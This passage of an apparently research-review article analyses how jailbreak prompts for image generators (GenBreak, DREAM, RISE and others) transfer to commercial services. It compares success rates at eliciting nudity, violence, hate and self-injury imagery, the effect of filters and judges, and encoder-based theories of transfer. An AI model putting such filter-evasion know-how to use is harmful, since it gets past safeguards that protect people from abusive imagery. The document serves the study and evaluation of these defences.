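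### Hosted open models and closed generators

In this experiment, Leonardo ran FLUX.1-dev and fal.ai ran FLUX.1-schnell. Both services are commercial in that they charge for access and add their own filters, but the models they ran are open. GenBreak's results on these services therefore amount to transfer from one open model to another, with an unknown filter added.

This makes the high rates less surprising. All 128 of ICER's universal prompts worked on an unfiltered copy of FLUX.1, which was already good evidence that the model would draw nudity on request. Leonardo's 70% rate also shows that its filter did little to prevent this when the prompts weren't explicit.

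When a service hosts an open model, researchers can also test that model without the service's filter. They could run the same 100 prompts on a downloaded copy of FLUX.1-schnell and count the harmful pictures. This would replace the range of 30% to 88% for fal.ai's generator with a single figure and show how effective the filter was. The downloaded copy might not match the hosted one exactly, because the host may have changed the model or its settings. Outsiders can't download DALL·E 3 or Midjourney, so they can't make this comparison for those models.

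Stable Diffusion 3 Medium shares two text encoders with FLUX.1, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 shares none. If prompts developed on the Medium model had worked much better on Leonardo and fal.ai, that would have suggested that shared encoders help prompts transfer. Wang and colleagues mention both source models when they introduce the commercial test, but they report only combined results, so the two cannot be compared.

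Two of GenBreak's three targets were hosted versions of FLUX.1. The third, Stability AI's Stable Image Core, had the lowest share of harmful images among those returned. ICER's rates were also much lower on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney than on open models. Both results are consistent with closed services being harder targets, but Stable Image Core, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney are too few to establish a general rule, and they were tested with different prompts and judges.

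The AutoPrompt examples, the *RISE* study and GenBreak all include Leonardo, but their results are comparable only if Leonardo was running the same model each time. If it was also using FLUX.1 when Liu and colleagues tested it, their examples show transfer between open models too.

### Does practice against filters explain the transfer?

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for GenBreak's success on the commercial services. They argue that training against an open model surrounded by filters prepares the prompt writer for commercial services, because that setup closely resembles the systems companies deploy. They also think the reward produced a stable writer whose prompts work consistently across models.

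The nudity results on two of the services support the idea that training against filters helps. GenBreak succeeded 70% of the time on Leonardo and 47% on Stability AI, while Curiosity, which was not rewarded for getting past filters, never succeeded on either. On fal.ai, GenBreak led by only eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +20.

An experiment by Chin and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also gives the idea some support. They compared five search methods with the model's image filter off and on. The filter lowered the success rate by at most 11 percentage points for ICER, FLIRT and SneakyPrompt, which work from the system's responses. It lowered the rate by 17 points for P4D and 33 for UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimise prompts using the model's weights. Methods that receive feedback from the whole system may be better at adapting to its filter, though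 the experiment doesn't show that the adaptation carries over to a different filter.

The claim that the training setup closely resembled the commercial services is weaker. Only 0.2% of Curiosity's violence prompts succeeded on filtered Stable Diffusion 2.1, but 55% did on Leonardo and 74% on fal.ai. For hate, the rates were 2.9%, 38% and 90%. The training filters were evidently much stricter than the services' filters on these subjects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may not match those of commercial systems. Training against an overly strict filter could still produce prompts that pass a more lenient one, so the prompts' success on the services does not show that the setup closely resembled them.

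In the *RISE* experiment, by contrast, training on a filtered open model did not help the prompt writer on DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 differed from the training system in its generator, filters and prompt rewriting, whereas two of GenBreak's targets were open models with filters, much like the systems it had trained on. Training against filters may help mainly when the target is built like the training system.

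GenBreak's lead over Curiosity could also have other causes. Its prompt-writing model started from a newer language model than the one Curiosity was designed around, and it was trained on thousands of example prompts before any reward-based training. Wang and colleagues found that without the reward for passing filters, the model had trouble getting past them, but they ran this test on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Sending prompts from both versions to Leonardo would have shown whether training with that reward also helps on a service with different filters.

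## Retests with stricter judges and filters

Most of the success rates reported for commercial services come from automatic judges, which can be wrong about most of the images they flag on a well-guarded service. In September 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues published reruns of earlier methods, with people checking most of the key results. They compared the methods only on female nudity, because every service in their study forbids it and their labellers judged it more consistently than other subjects. They did not rerun ICER or GenBreak, so the success rates for those methods still come from automatic judges.

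### Earlier methods on DALL·E 3

SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt reword explicit prompts so that filters accept them. Kharlapenko and colleagues first reproduced each method on an open model to check that their version worked, then tried it on DALL·E 3.

| Method | Open model | Originally reported | Rerun on open model | Rerun on DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Safe Stable Diffusion, strong | 100% | 100% | 0% |
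| PGJ | Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| MACPrompt | Safe Stable Diffusion, strong | 96% | 92% | 0% |

The rates on the open models come from each method's own judge. On DALL·E 3, both those judges and the human reviewers found no successes, so stricter judging doesn't explain the zeros. DALL·E 3 was a much harder target than the open models. SneakyPrompt and MACPrompt started from a collection of about 200 prompts. If all 200 were tested on DALL·E 3, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

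The team seems to have run these searches on DALL·E 3 itself, which would make the zeros attack success rates, not transfer rates. A failed search on DALL·E 3 doesn't rule out transfer to it from an open model. In *FLIRT*, prompts found on plain Stable Diffusion did better on the most heavily defended version than prompts found by searching on that version directly, even though they hadn't been adapted to it.

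The choice of judge mattered much more for three methods that train a prompt writer. Curiosity succeeded every time on a local test system according to its own detector, but the calibrated judge found no successes. For FGPI, the number of successes fell from 55 of 75 prompts to 5. The third method, RPG-RT, trains directly on DALL·E 3, where its originally reported success rate was 31%. In the rerun, NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts (52%) as successes, while the calibrated judge counted only 3 images from 990 attempts (0.3%). Comparing these two percentages exaggerates the fall, because the first is based on prompts and the second on images. If the three images came from three different prompts, the calibrated judge's success rate would be 9% of prompts.

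Inaccurate judges inflated the methods' reported success rates and also made the methods worse, because a prompt writer trained on such a judge's scores learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly flags. When Kharlapenko and colleagues trained the same methods on the calibrated judge's scores, the share of successful images on the local system rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity and from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI. On DALL·E 3, the share for RPG-RT rose from 0.3% to 1.7%.

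Training contributed little to RPG-RT's few successes on DALL·E 3. The successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined parts of the human-written prompts it started from, and when the team substituted simpler starting prompts, none succeeded. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, companies often block human-written prompts that used to work. If so, a prompt that transfers to a service one month may fail there the next, even if the generator hasn't changed.

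### The DREAM prompts, tested twice

The retest most relevant to transfer comes from *DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model to write unsafe prompts for the open model Stable Diffusion 1.5, rewarding it for variety as well as harm. For its commercial test, *DREAM* trained the language model with text and image filters in place, then tried the same 50 randomly chosen prompts on four services. The table gives averages for sexual and violent content.

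| Service | Prompts accepted | Attempts that returned an image | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram | 98.4% | 96.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepAI | 89.0% | 79.0% | 55.7% |
| Midjourney | 60.3% | 60.3% | 35.7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 60.8% | 47.9% | 32.3% |

Three of the paper's authors judged the images by majority vote, so these rates don't depend on an automatic judge. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the services share some vulnerabilities, possibly because the underlying models are similar.

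Kharlapenko and colleagues tested 2,048 of the prompts that the DREAM team later released, half from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a text filter and half from the same model with an image filter. According to the calibrated judge, 0.8% succeeded on DALL·E 3 (about 16 prompts if the rate covers the whole set) and none succeeded on GPT-Image-2. If all 2,048 prompts were tested on GPT-Image-2, the true success rate there is probably below 0.2%, even allowing for violations that the judge misses.

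In the retest, DREAM's prompts had a success rate of 0.8% on DALL·E 3, compared with 32.3% in the DREAM paper, which is about 40 times as high. Roughly 60% of the prompts had worked on the filtered source models, so at most about 1.3% of those also worked on DALL·E 3.

The gap between 32.3% and 0.8% is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 32.3% with 50 prompts is about 13 percentage points. The calibrated judge's misses don't explain it either. The judge detected 70% of the nudity violations on DALL·E 3 in earlier checks, so correcting for those it missed would raise 0.8% only to about 1.1%.

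The two teams may have defined success differently, however. Kharlapenko's team wrote its criteria to exclude borderline images, some of which the DREAM team may have accepted. The retest may also have used only sexual prompts, which would fit its focus on nudity. If so, its result should be compared with DREAM's rate for sexual prompts alone, but the DREAM paper gives only the 32.3% average for sexual and violent prompts. The rate for sexual prompts could be as low as 0% if the rate for violent ones was 64.6%.

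OpenAI may also have tightened DALL·E 3's filters between the two tests. The number of images per prompt could explain a smaller part of the gap. DREAM usually allowed three, and the retest doesn't report how many it allowed.

Some of the released prompts differ from those in the paper. AntigoneRandy writes in the *DREAM* repository's notes that the team regenerated them later and that the new ones did better in local tests in most cases. Weakness on the source models therefore probably doesn't explain why the prompts did poorly in the retest. AntigoneRandy also warns that a model that resists these prompts isn't necessarily safe, because the team wrote them against particular models, and recommends training a new writer on the system under test. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not do this with DREAM. Their retest is evidence that these prompts transferred poorly, but it gives little indication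 of how well DREAM would work if someone trained it on DALL·E 3.

### Changing only the filter

A low success rate on a commercial service has several possible causes. Kharlapenko and colleagues isolated one, the filter, on their local system of FLUX.2 klein and OpenAI's moderation classifier. The classifier scores sexual content from 0 to 1, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. They compared a loose threshold of 0.85 with a strict one of 0.05, using the same generator for both.

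The team trained prompt writers in the loose setting and tested them in both the loose and strict settings. It also tried to train them in the strict setting from the start. The table shows the share of images that the calibrated judge counted as violations.

| Prompt writer | Trained loose, tested loose | Trained loose, tested strict | Trained strict, tested strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5% | – | – |
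| FGPI, original scoring | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FGPI, calibrated judge | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity, calibrated judge | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

The writers produced new prompts for each test but got no feedback from the strict setting, so the prompts should have been much the same kind in both tests. This makes the experiment nearly as good as running identical prompts twice.

The FGPI tests used 75 prompts with five rewrites each, or 375 images if each rewrite produced one. No successes in 375 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, or somewhat more if rewrites of the same prompt tend to succeed together. The fall from 8.3% to zero is far too large to be due to chance.

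Transfer from the loose filter to the strict one was close to zero, even though the two systems had the same text encoder, training data and generator. Transfer in the other direction should be nearly perfect, because any image that passes the strict filter would also pass the loose one. A transfer rate of zero to a commercial service is therefore no evidence that its generator lacks the source model's weakness, since the filter may be blocking the unsafe images.

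The strict filter didn't stop everything. While collecting training examples for FGPI from 312 starting scenarios, the team got 51 violations from 1,444 attempts in the loose setting (3.5%) and 3 from 1,550 in the strict one (0.2%). Three examples are too few to train a writer on, which explains the zeros in the last column. RISE, the team's own search method, did better when it ran in the strict setting, where an average of 4.75% of its prompts succeeded by the automatic judge, with three images per prompt. Training a writer behind a loose filter doesn't select for prompts that can pass the strict one.

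It is less certain how closely the strict setting resembles a real service. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose it because earlier methods fail there much as they do on commercial services. Their version of another method, JANUS, worked in the loose setting but failed in the strict one and on DALL·E 3. But two systems can block the same attacks for different reasons. A threshold of 0.05 presumably also blocks many harmless images, and the paper doesn't report how many.

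*DREAM* includes a smaller test that does report how many harmless images the filter blocks. Li, Wang and colleagues used the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* as an image filter on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and set it to block either 1% or 5% of harmless images. Moving from 1% to 5% cut DREAM's success rate from 43.3% to 16.7%, MMA-Diffusion's from 23.3% to 6.7% and FLIRT's from 6.7% to zero, as judged by three of the authors. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 30 prompts, so the exact sizes of the falls are uncertain, but all three methods lost more than half of their successes.

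In the same paper, changing the generator's weights reduced transfer less. The team trained a prompt writer on a version of Stable Diffusion retrained to avoid nudity, then tested the prompt writer on other systems without further training.

| New system | Writer from the first system | Writer trained on the new system |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 57.4% | 72.1% |
| UCE | 77.4% | 89.0% |
| RECE | 75.5% | 91.3% |
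| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its image filter | 40.7% | 64.7% |

ESD, UCE and RECE are other methods of removing a concept from the model's weights. On systems that use them, the transferred prompt writer did at least 80% as well as one trained for the purpose, compared with 63% on the system with a filter. These results fit the idea that filters are the greater obstacle, but all of these systems come from the same original model, and a generator from another company could differ much more.

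GPT-Image-2's API has two moderation levels, a strict default and a much more permissive one. Outsiders could run the same prompts at both levels to measure how much filters matter on a commercial service, which would nearly repeat the threshold experiment. Kharlapenko and colleagues show a few blurred examples from the permissive level but give no success rates for it.

### New searches on current services

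These services may have weaknesses that earlier methods missed. Kharlapenko and colleagues also ran RISE directly on each service. Most methods improve one prompt at a time, whereas RISE improves general written instructions, which a language model then turns into many different prompts. For each service, RISE used 2,500 attempts to develop the instructions, then 1,500 more to apply the best five. The table shows the share of prompts for which people confirmed explicit nudity in at least one of three images.

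| Service | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2, default moderation | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | Not run |

At three images per prompt, 1,500 attempts allow for 500 prompts, so the 3.3% rate on GPT-Image-2 means that at most about 16 prompts succeeded. Leonardo's first-stage rate was seven times that of the next most permissive service. GenBreak also had its highest nudity rate, 70%, on Leonardo, probably in part because the service is permissive.

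The team found violations in four other categories on all three of the main services. Checking every flagged image by hand would have taken too long, so for most categories the team multiplied the automatic rate by the judge's precision on a labelled sample. The exception was self-injury on DALL·E 3, where people checked all the flagged results.

| Subject | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
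|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Most of these rates are higher than those for nudity, but they are less reliable. Labellers agreed less on DALL·E 3's images in these categories than they did on nudity, with kappas ranging from 0.24 for hate to 0.38 for self-injury. For hate and suicide on the two newer services, the precision figures come from one person's labels of 60 images per run. The adjustment also removes false alarms but does not add back the violations the judge missed.

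The services were vulnerable on different subjects. DALL·E 3 had the highest rates for nudity and hate but almost none for self-injury, which was the easiest subject on Nano Banana 2. The pattern across subjects should be more alike if all three had the same weaknesses behind equally strict filters. Part of the difference may come from the search, since the team used another language model to write DALL·E 3's prompts for self-injury and graphic violence after the usual one found too little.

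RISE searched each service separately, so none of these figures is a transfer rate. Kharlapenko and colleagues write that instructions developed on one service can serve as a starting point for a search on another, but they report no success rates for this in the paper or its appendices. In the appendix on transfer, the language model that writes the prompts changes but the image generator stays the same. The closest measurement is of the trained writer, which improved on the local system but not on DALL·E 3.

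The team could have run a better test with what it already had, by sending the confirmed prompts from each service to the other two and having people label the resulting images. This would have given the first human-verified transfer rates between these generators.

### How far to trust the retests

Kharlapenko and colleagues describe their reruns as "best effort". FGPI's inventors had released no code, so the team rebuilt the method from its description. They ran their version on the local system, so FGPI's published rate of 85.71% on DALL·E 3 was not directly retested. They also replaced the language model in PGJ, because the original now refuses the task, and they lacked the starting prompts for JANUS. A poor reconstruction could fail where the original would have worked. This is less of a concern for SneakyPrompt, PGJ, MACPrompt and RPG-RT, since the reruns came within four points of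 the published rates on open models. The DREAM retest avoids this problem because it used the original team's prompts.

The retests focused on nudity, so the zeros may not hold for other subjects. Services guard closely against nudity, and RISE had more success with most other subjects. GenBreak's and DREAM's commercial results include violence, and a retest on violence might have reproduced more of them.

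Members of the research team also labelled the images, with little written guidance. They had an interest in the outcome, since strict labels for earlier methods make a new one look better by comparison. But the same standard nearly halved RISE's own rate on DALL·E 3, and six other AI models agreed with the calibrated judge on 75% to 84% of 582 images. This agreement gives some support to the automatic judge but not to the human labels, which no outside group has checked. The DREAM team also labelled its own commercial results, so both groups in the dispute over its prompts graded their own work.

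The researchers work for White Circle, a Paris company whose software checks the inputs and outputs of its clients' AI models. The company has raised $11 million, according to Fortune's *White Circle raises 11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026). Its website, *Control AI Safety*, advertises automated red teaming and guardrails. White Circle therefore benefits commercially from two of the paper's findings, that rival methods do badly and that major services still produce forbidden images. The team plans to release its code and nudity criteria but is withholding the successful prompts and instructions for safety reasons, so outsiders won't be able to check the exact rates.

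Some of the experiments can no longer be repeated because OpenAI has removed DALL·E 3 from its API. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* scheduled the removal for 12 May 2026, and Notebookcheck confirms it. OpenAI will also remove GPT-Image-2 from the API on 10 February 2027 and recommends its 2.6 models as replacements. OpenAI says the safeguards of the intermediate version, 2.5, have the same foundations as GPT-Image-2's. The findings may therefore partly apply to later models, but only new tests could show to what extent.

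### A high rate between commercial generators

By contrast, *TY=>0* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts found on GPT-Image-2 succeeded more than 70% of the time on each of three other recent commercial generators. These prompts were meant to produce dangerous or abusive writing inside an image rather than a forbidden scene. Image filters designed mainly for nudity and violence may miss such writing, and all four generators were chosen for their ability to produce readable text. The prompts could therefore transfer well because the services have the same gap in their filters, even if their generators have little else in common.

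The judge may also explain some of the difference. GPT-5 scored each image for severity and usefulness to someone with harmful aims, and a score of 4 out of 5 was enough for success. Kharlapenko's team instead required people to confirm an explicit violation. Xie and colleagues report that manual review agreed with more than 95% of GPT-5's judgements, so the type of harm probably matters more.

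## Why written prompts can transfer when internal vectors do not

Transfer rates vary widely even between open models that have no filters, so part of the explanation must lie inside the generators. One theory is that transfer depends on where an attack acts. A data-space attack changes the model's input, which for an image generator is the written prompt. A representation-space attack changes the vectors that the network computes from that input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that data-space attacks can transfer between models, while representation-space attacks generally can't unless the models arrange their internal vectors in the same way.

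Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. Text jailbreaks often carry over from one language model to another, and altered photographs that fool one image classifier often fool others. It was therefore puzzling that two teams found almost no transfer to other models when they altered images to jailbreak vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text.

### Two networks with the same function

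The argument starts with two networks that always give the same output but use different internal vectors. The first network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x). It then multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the output is

f(x) = w · φ(x).

The second network, g, holds the same information in different coordinates. Its vectors are ψ(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, so the conversion loses nothing. Its weights are v = Qᵀw. The two conversions cancel:

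g(x) = v · ψ(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f(x).

If an attacker changes the input by d, the same cancellation gives g(x + d) = f(x + d), so the change has the same effect on both networks. This is true whether a person or software found the change.

If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal vector, the outputs are

- first network: w · (φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · δ
- second network: v · (ψ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · Qδ

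The effects are equal if w · Qδ = w · δ. This could happen by coincidence for one particular δ, but it holds for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which most invertible matrices do not satisfy.

Suppose φ(x) is (1, 5) in the first network and the weights are (2, 0), so the output is 2. The second network stores the same numbers in reverse order, as (5, 1), with weights (0, 2), so its output is also 2. Adding 1 to the first number in each vector raises the first network's output to 4 but leaves the second's at 2, because the second network gives that number a weight of zero. If a change to the input turned the first network's vector into (2, 5), it would also turn the second's into (5, 2), and both outputs would rise to 4.

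### How much survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues define the transfer ratio, R, as the effect on the target network divided by the effect on the source network. They consider the most effective δ of a given length, which points in the same direction as w, and assume that Q is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. The ratio is then

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. A ratio of 1 means full transfer and 0 means none. If R is negative, the attack pushes the target's output in the wrong direction.

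When vectors have many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so R is usually near zero. Its probability density is proportional to (1 − r²) raised to the power (H − 3)/2, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/H. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is approximately

√(2 / (πH)).

The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.x have 768 numbers each. For H = 768, the average size of R is about 0.03, so only about 3% of the effect survives, and half the time it points the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues also give an upper limit on the chance that R reaches a size t:

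P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2).

For t = 0.1 and H = 768, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect survives is limited to about 4%. This limit is loose, and the exact distribution gives a chance of about 0.55%.

### Tests on real networks

The test closest to the theorem used ten copies of ResNet18, a small image classifier, trained on the same data and differing only in their random seed. Each copy classified about 95% of the pictures correctly. The team looked for a single change that would make the classifier assign 20 pictures of one class to another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies not used in the search. Changes to the internal vectors worked far less often on those copies. Larger changes didn't help, nor did optimising against as many as seven copies at once. Changes at the first layer transferred occasionally, perhaps because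 the copies' vectors had not yet diverged much there.

The team also tested eight language models in three groups. Models in the same group had internal vectors of the same length, so the researchers could copy an attack from one to another. They optimised 80 vectors to make the source model comply when placed before a harmful request. These vectors mostly had no effect on the other models. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the classifiers, because results varied greatly over five runs even on the source model. For the comparison with text attacks on language models, the team used another group's earlier results instead of running its own test under the same conditions.

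The same type of attack did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model (the original and 12 snapshots from further training on three datasets). Gupta and colleagues measured how closely the models' vectors for the same text aligned in direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Every pair of related versions scored above 0.9, while pairs of independently developed models scored below 0.05.

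A second measure, CKA, compares the overall arrangement of the vectors and ignores rotations. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. Like the two networks in the derivation, these pairs seem to have nearly the same arrangement of vectors but in unrelated directions. However, CKA can overstate similarity with few samples, and the team used only 100 texts.

In the last set of tests, the team optimised short pieces of text on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others. The attacks' success rate on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%, and was often higher on models built around the same language model as the source.

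It is debatable whether the images that failed to transfer between vision-language models should count as inputs or internal changes. Images are inputs, and altered pixels transferred well between the classifiers. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless treat them as internal changes in this case, because an adapter converts each picture into vectors for the language model, and every model's adapter does this differently. If researchers could reclassify an input as internal whenever an attack failed to transfer, they could never refute the theory. However, the team has separate evidence for its explanation. Attacks transferred when it optimised the vectors that come out of the adapter, using only the language model behind it. This suggests that the adapters were the obstacle, and that transfer depends less on whether the altered material is an input or an internal vector than on whether the two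 models process it in the same way.

### What counts as an internal vector in an image generator

In an image generator, f could be the score an image judge gives the finished picture. For small enough changes to the text vectors, this score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of them, and w then describes how strongly each number affects the score. Because the score isn't exactly a weighted sum, the theorem is at best an approximation for generators.

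The text encoder first looks up a starting vector for each token, then processes these vectors through several layers. Textual inversion learns a new starting vector from a few pictures, for example of someone's cat, so that a made-up word in the prompt produces images of that cat. Users can't type this vector because it is internal to the model, so they can't use it on a service that accepts only text.

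Gradient-optimised strings are a less clear-cut case, because software fits them to one encoder's vectors, but they are still text that anyone can type into another model. Under the theorem, they would transfer as perfectly as any other text.

If two generators use the same frozen text encoder, their text vectors have the same coordinates. At the encoder's output, Q is then the identity matrix, so the condition wᵀQ = wᵀ holds. A learned vector can therefore transfer too, although the rest of the second generator may respond to it differently. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, found that vectors learned on two altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 worked on other versions with the same encoder 74% to 93% of the time for dogs in general, but only 2% to 46% for one breed.

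A learned vector may not fit a generator with a different encoder. The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 2.1 have 1,024 numbers instead of 768, and Stable Diffusion XL needs a separate learned vector for each of its two encoders, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*.

Converting the vector can sometimes overcome this difference. In the theorem, an attacker who knew Q could restore the full effect by adding Q⁻¹δ to the second network's vector instead of δ. *BRAT* (2024) describes a practical equivalent for ordinary image generation, a trained adapter that maps one encoder's vectors into another's space. Users can then learn a vector on a small encoder and use it with a generator built around a much larger one.

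### Learned vectors that lose their effect

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, tested conversion on a large scale with harmless subjects, moving vectors between Stable Diffusion 2.1, an object detector called OWL-v2 and a CLIP-type image classifier. Only one of these models generates images, so the experiment doesn't directly measure transfer between generators. But each model processes text with its own encoder, so the same problem of mismatched coordinates arises.

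The team calculated a conversion T between each pair of models from more than 40,000 words that both models know. If a word has the vector y in one model and x in the other, T is the matrix that minimises the average of

‖x − Ty‖².

To check the conversion, the researchers calculated it without some words, then used it to move those words' vectors from one model to another. The converted vectors worked nearly as well as the second model's own, with a small loss in the detector. Adding slight random noise to them made little difference.

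The team then learned new vectors for 40 subjects, including a vase, a sombrero and a particular cat, using eight pictures of each. These vectors worked well on the model they were learned on but usually lost much of their effect after conversion. The table compares the performance of the converted vectors with that of vectors learned on the receiving model. Each figure is the best result from four collections of pictures, so typical results were lower.

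| Learned on | Moved to | Best relative performance |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Generator | 84% |
| Detector | Generator | 30% |
| Generator | Classifier | 59% |
| Detector | Classifier | 26% |
| Generator | Detector | 28% |
| Classifier | Detector | 28% |

Differences between the models' coordinates can't fully explain these losses, because the same conversion worked for words but failed for learned vectors. A more flexible, nonlinear conversion did slightly worse. The models apparently respond similarly to vectors that represent words but differently to many of the vectors that optimisation finds.

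Trabucco and colleagues found other signs that learned vectors are unlike words. A learned vector could be closer to "strawberry" than to any other word and still make Stable Diffusion draw a sombrero. Vectors that started from an unrelated word did as well as those that started from the right one. The vectors had most of their effect in the last layers of the text encoder, and this effect largely disappeared when the researchers moved them to another model. The researchers compare the vectors to adversarial attacks, even though the subjects of the images were harmless.

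The difference in tasks may account for some of the losses. A vector used for classification only has to distinguish a picture's subject from the others in the set, whereas a generator needs enough detail to draw it. Vectors from the classifier did make Stable Diffusion draw common subjects such as cats and cars, but they lost the details of particular objects. Vectors might therefore transfer better between two generators than they did in this experiment.

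### When the functions differ

The theorem guarantees that text transfers only between networks that compute exactly the same function. No two independently trained generators do, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation. A prompt therefore transfers between real generators only to the extent that both respond to it in the same way.

Two generators are most likely to respond similarly to ordinary descriptions, because both learned from large numbers of captions. Training does little to make them respond similarly to a string that resembles nothing in either training set. This would parallel what Trabucco and colleagues found for vectors, with plain descriptions behaving like their word vectors and gradient-optimised strings more like their learned vectors.

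The assumption of a random rotation can also be wrong, as with the related Llama models, and internal vectors would then transfer better than the theorem predicts. Gupta and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the internal vectors of different models become more alike as the models grow. If so, attacks on internal vectors may transfer more often between future models, even those from different companies.

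### Text designed to work on one model

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt to Verify Your Models*, looked for text that affects only one generator, to help customers check whether a third-party service really runs the model it advertises. Their prompts are harmless descriptions of subjects such as cats, birds and grapes, each with a short, meaningless ending. The ending makes the intended model's picture depart from the description, while other models should still draw what is described. The search favoured endings that changed the prompt's vector in the intended model's encoder but left it nearly unchanged in other encoders.

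The team wrote prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, Hunyuan-DiT and Openjourney, a fine-tuned relative of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each prompt combined a description with an ending written for one of these models. An automatic score measured how well each picture matched the description alone. On the intended model, the endings lowered this score by 7 to 13 points from about 30. On the other three models, the scores fell by less than five points or rose, with one exception.

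The exception was the two related models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Openjourney. A prompt written for either one also lowered the other's score by about seven points, but the prompt written in the opposite direction did not. Openjourney was also the hardest model to identify.

Guo and colleagues used the scores to decide whether a picture came from the model in question, and the next table shows how often they were right. The published error rates imply that half of the test pictures came from that model, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. In the harder test, the other pictures came from eight models left out of the search, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.

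| Other models in the test | One picture | Average of five pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the search | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| Not included in the search | 90.6% | 95.4% |

These are averages over the four intended models. The lowest result from a single picture was 81%, for Openjourney in the harder test.

The results show that text can be largely specific to one model, which the theorem rules out for networks with identical functions. They don't show how common such text is, because Guo and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates for each of ten descriptions and used the most effective prompt for each model. The accuracy figures aren't transfer rates either, because a prompt could have some effect on a second model and still identify the first. Prompts for Openjourney sometimes worked on Playground v2, a model outside the search, though less often than on Openjourney.

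In one case, Guo and colleagues dropped the requirement that the ending leave other models unaffected. Like the model-specific ending, the new one made Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw a bulldozer instead of a cat, but bulldozers also appeared in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Hunyuan-DiT. Searches for unsafe prompts don't normally penalise transfer, so the prompts they find are probably less specific to the source model than the ones Guo and colleagues designed.

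## Evidence on shared text encoders

Training a text encoder is expensive, so many generators reuse one that another organization has already trained. Let f be the encoder and G the rest of the generator, so that the picture for a prompt p is G(f(p)), apart from the effect of the random starting noise. Suppose an odd string q happens to have exactly the same vectors as a plain request p. Then f(q) = f(p), and for any two generators G₁ and G₂ that use this encoder alone,

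G₁(f(q)) = G₁(f(p)) and G₂(f(q)) = G₂(f(p)).

Both generators will treat the string q as the plain request p, even if they were trained on different images. A generator with a second encoder, h, also receives h(q), which may be very different from h(p), so the string should have less effect on that generator.

If shared text encoders explain transfer, prompts should transfer less between generators that have less of their encoders in common. A prompt built using only an encoder should work on every generator that uses that encoder. Replacing the encoder, or retraining it to resist manipulation, should stop such prompts from working.

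### Transfer between different encoders

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between two separately trained encoders in *Cheating Suffix*, which appears to be an earlier version of *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*. Their method, MMP-Attack, searches for a four-word ending that makes a prompt for one subject produce an image of another. They used five harmless subjects (a car, a dog, a person, a bird and a knife), which gave 20 ordered pairs. The search used only a CLIP model, not the image generator, and excluded the target's name and its closest synonyms.

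The team generated 100 pictures with each ending. A picture counted as a success if an object detector found the new subject and not the original one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's CLIP and version 2.1 uses OpenCLIP.

| Ending | Success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Success on Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for 1.4's encoder | 81.8% | 50.4% |
| Written for 2.1's encoder | 66.8% | 86.4% |
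| Random words | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These are attack success rates, because the team tested every ending on the second model, including any that had done badly on the first. The last two rows are identical for both models on every measure in the paper, which suggests a copying error, but the true rates are presumably close to zero on both models.

Endings written for the other model's encoder succeeded less often than endings written for the model's own, by 36 percentage points on version 2.1 and 15 on version 1.4, which fits the first prediction. However, they still kept 58% and 82% of the success rate of the model's own endings, so more than half of the effect did not depend on the exact weights of one encoder.

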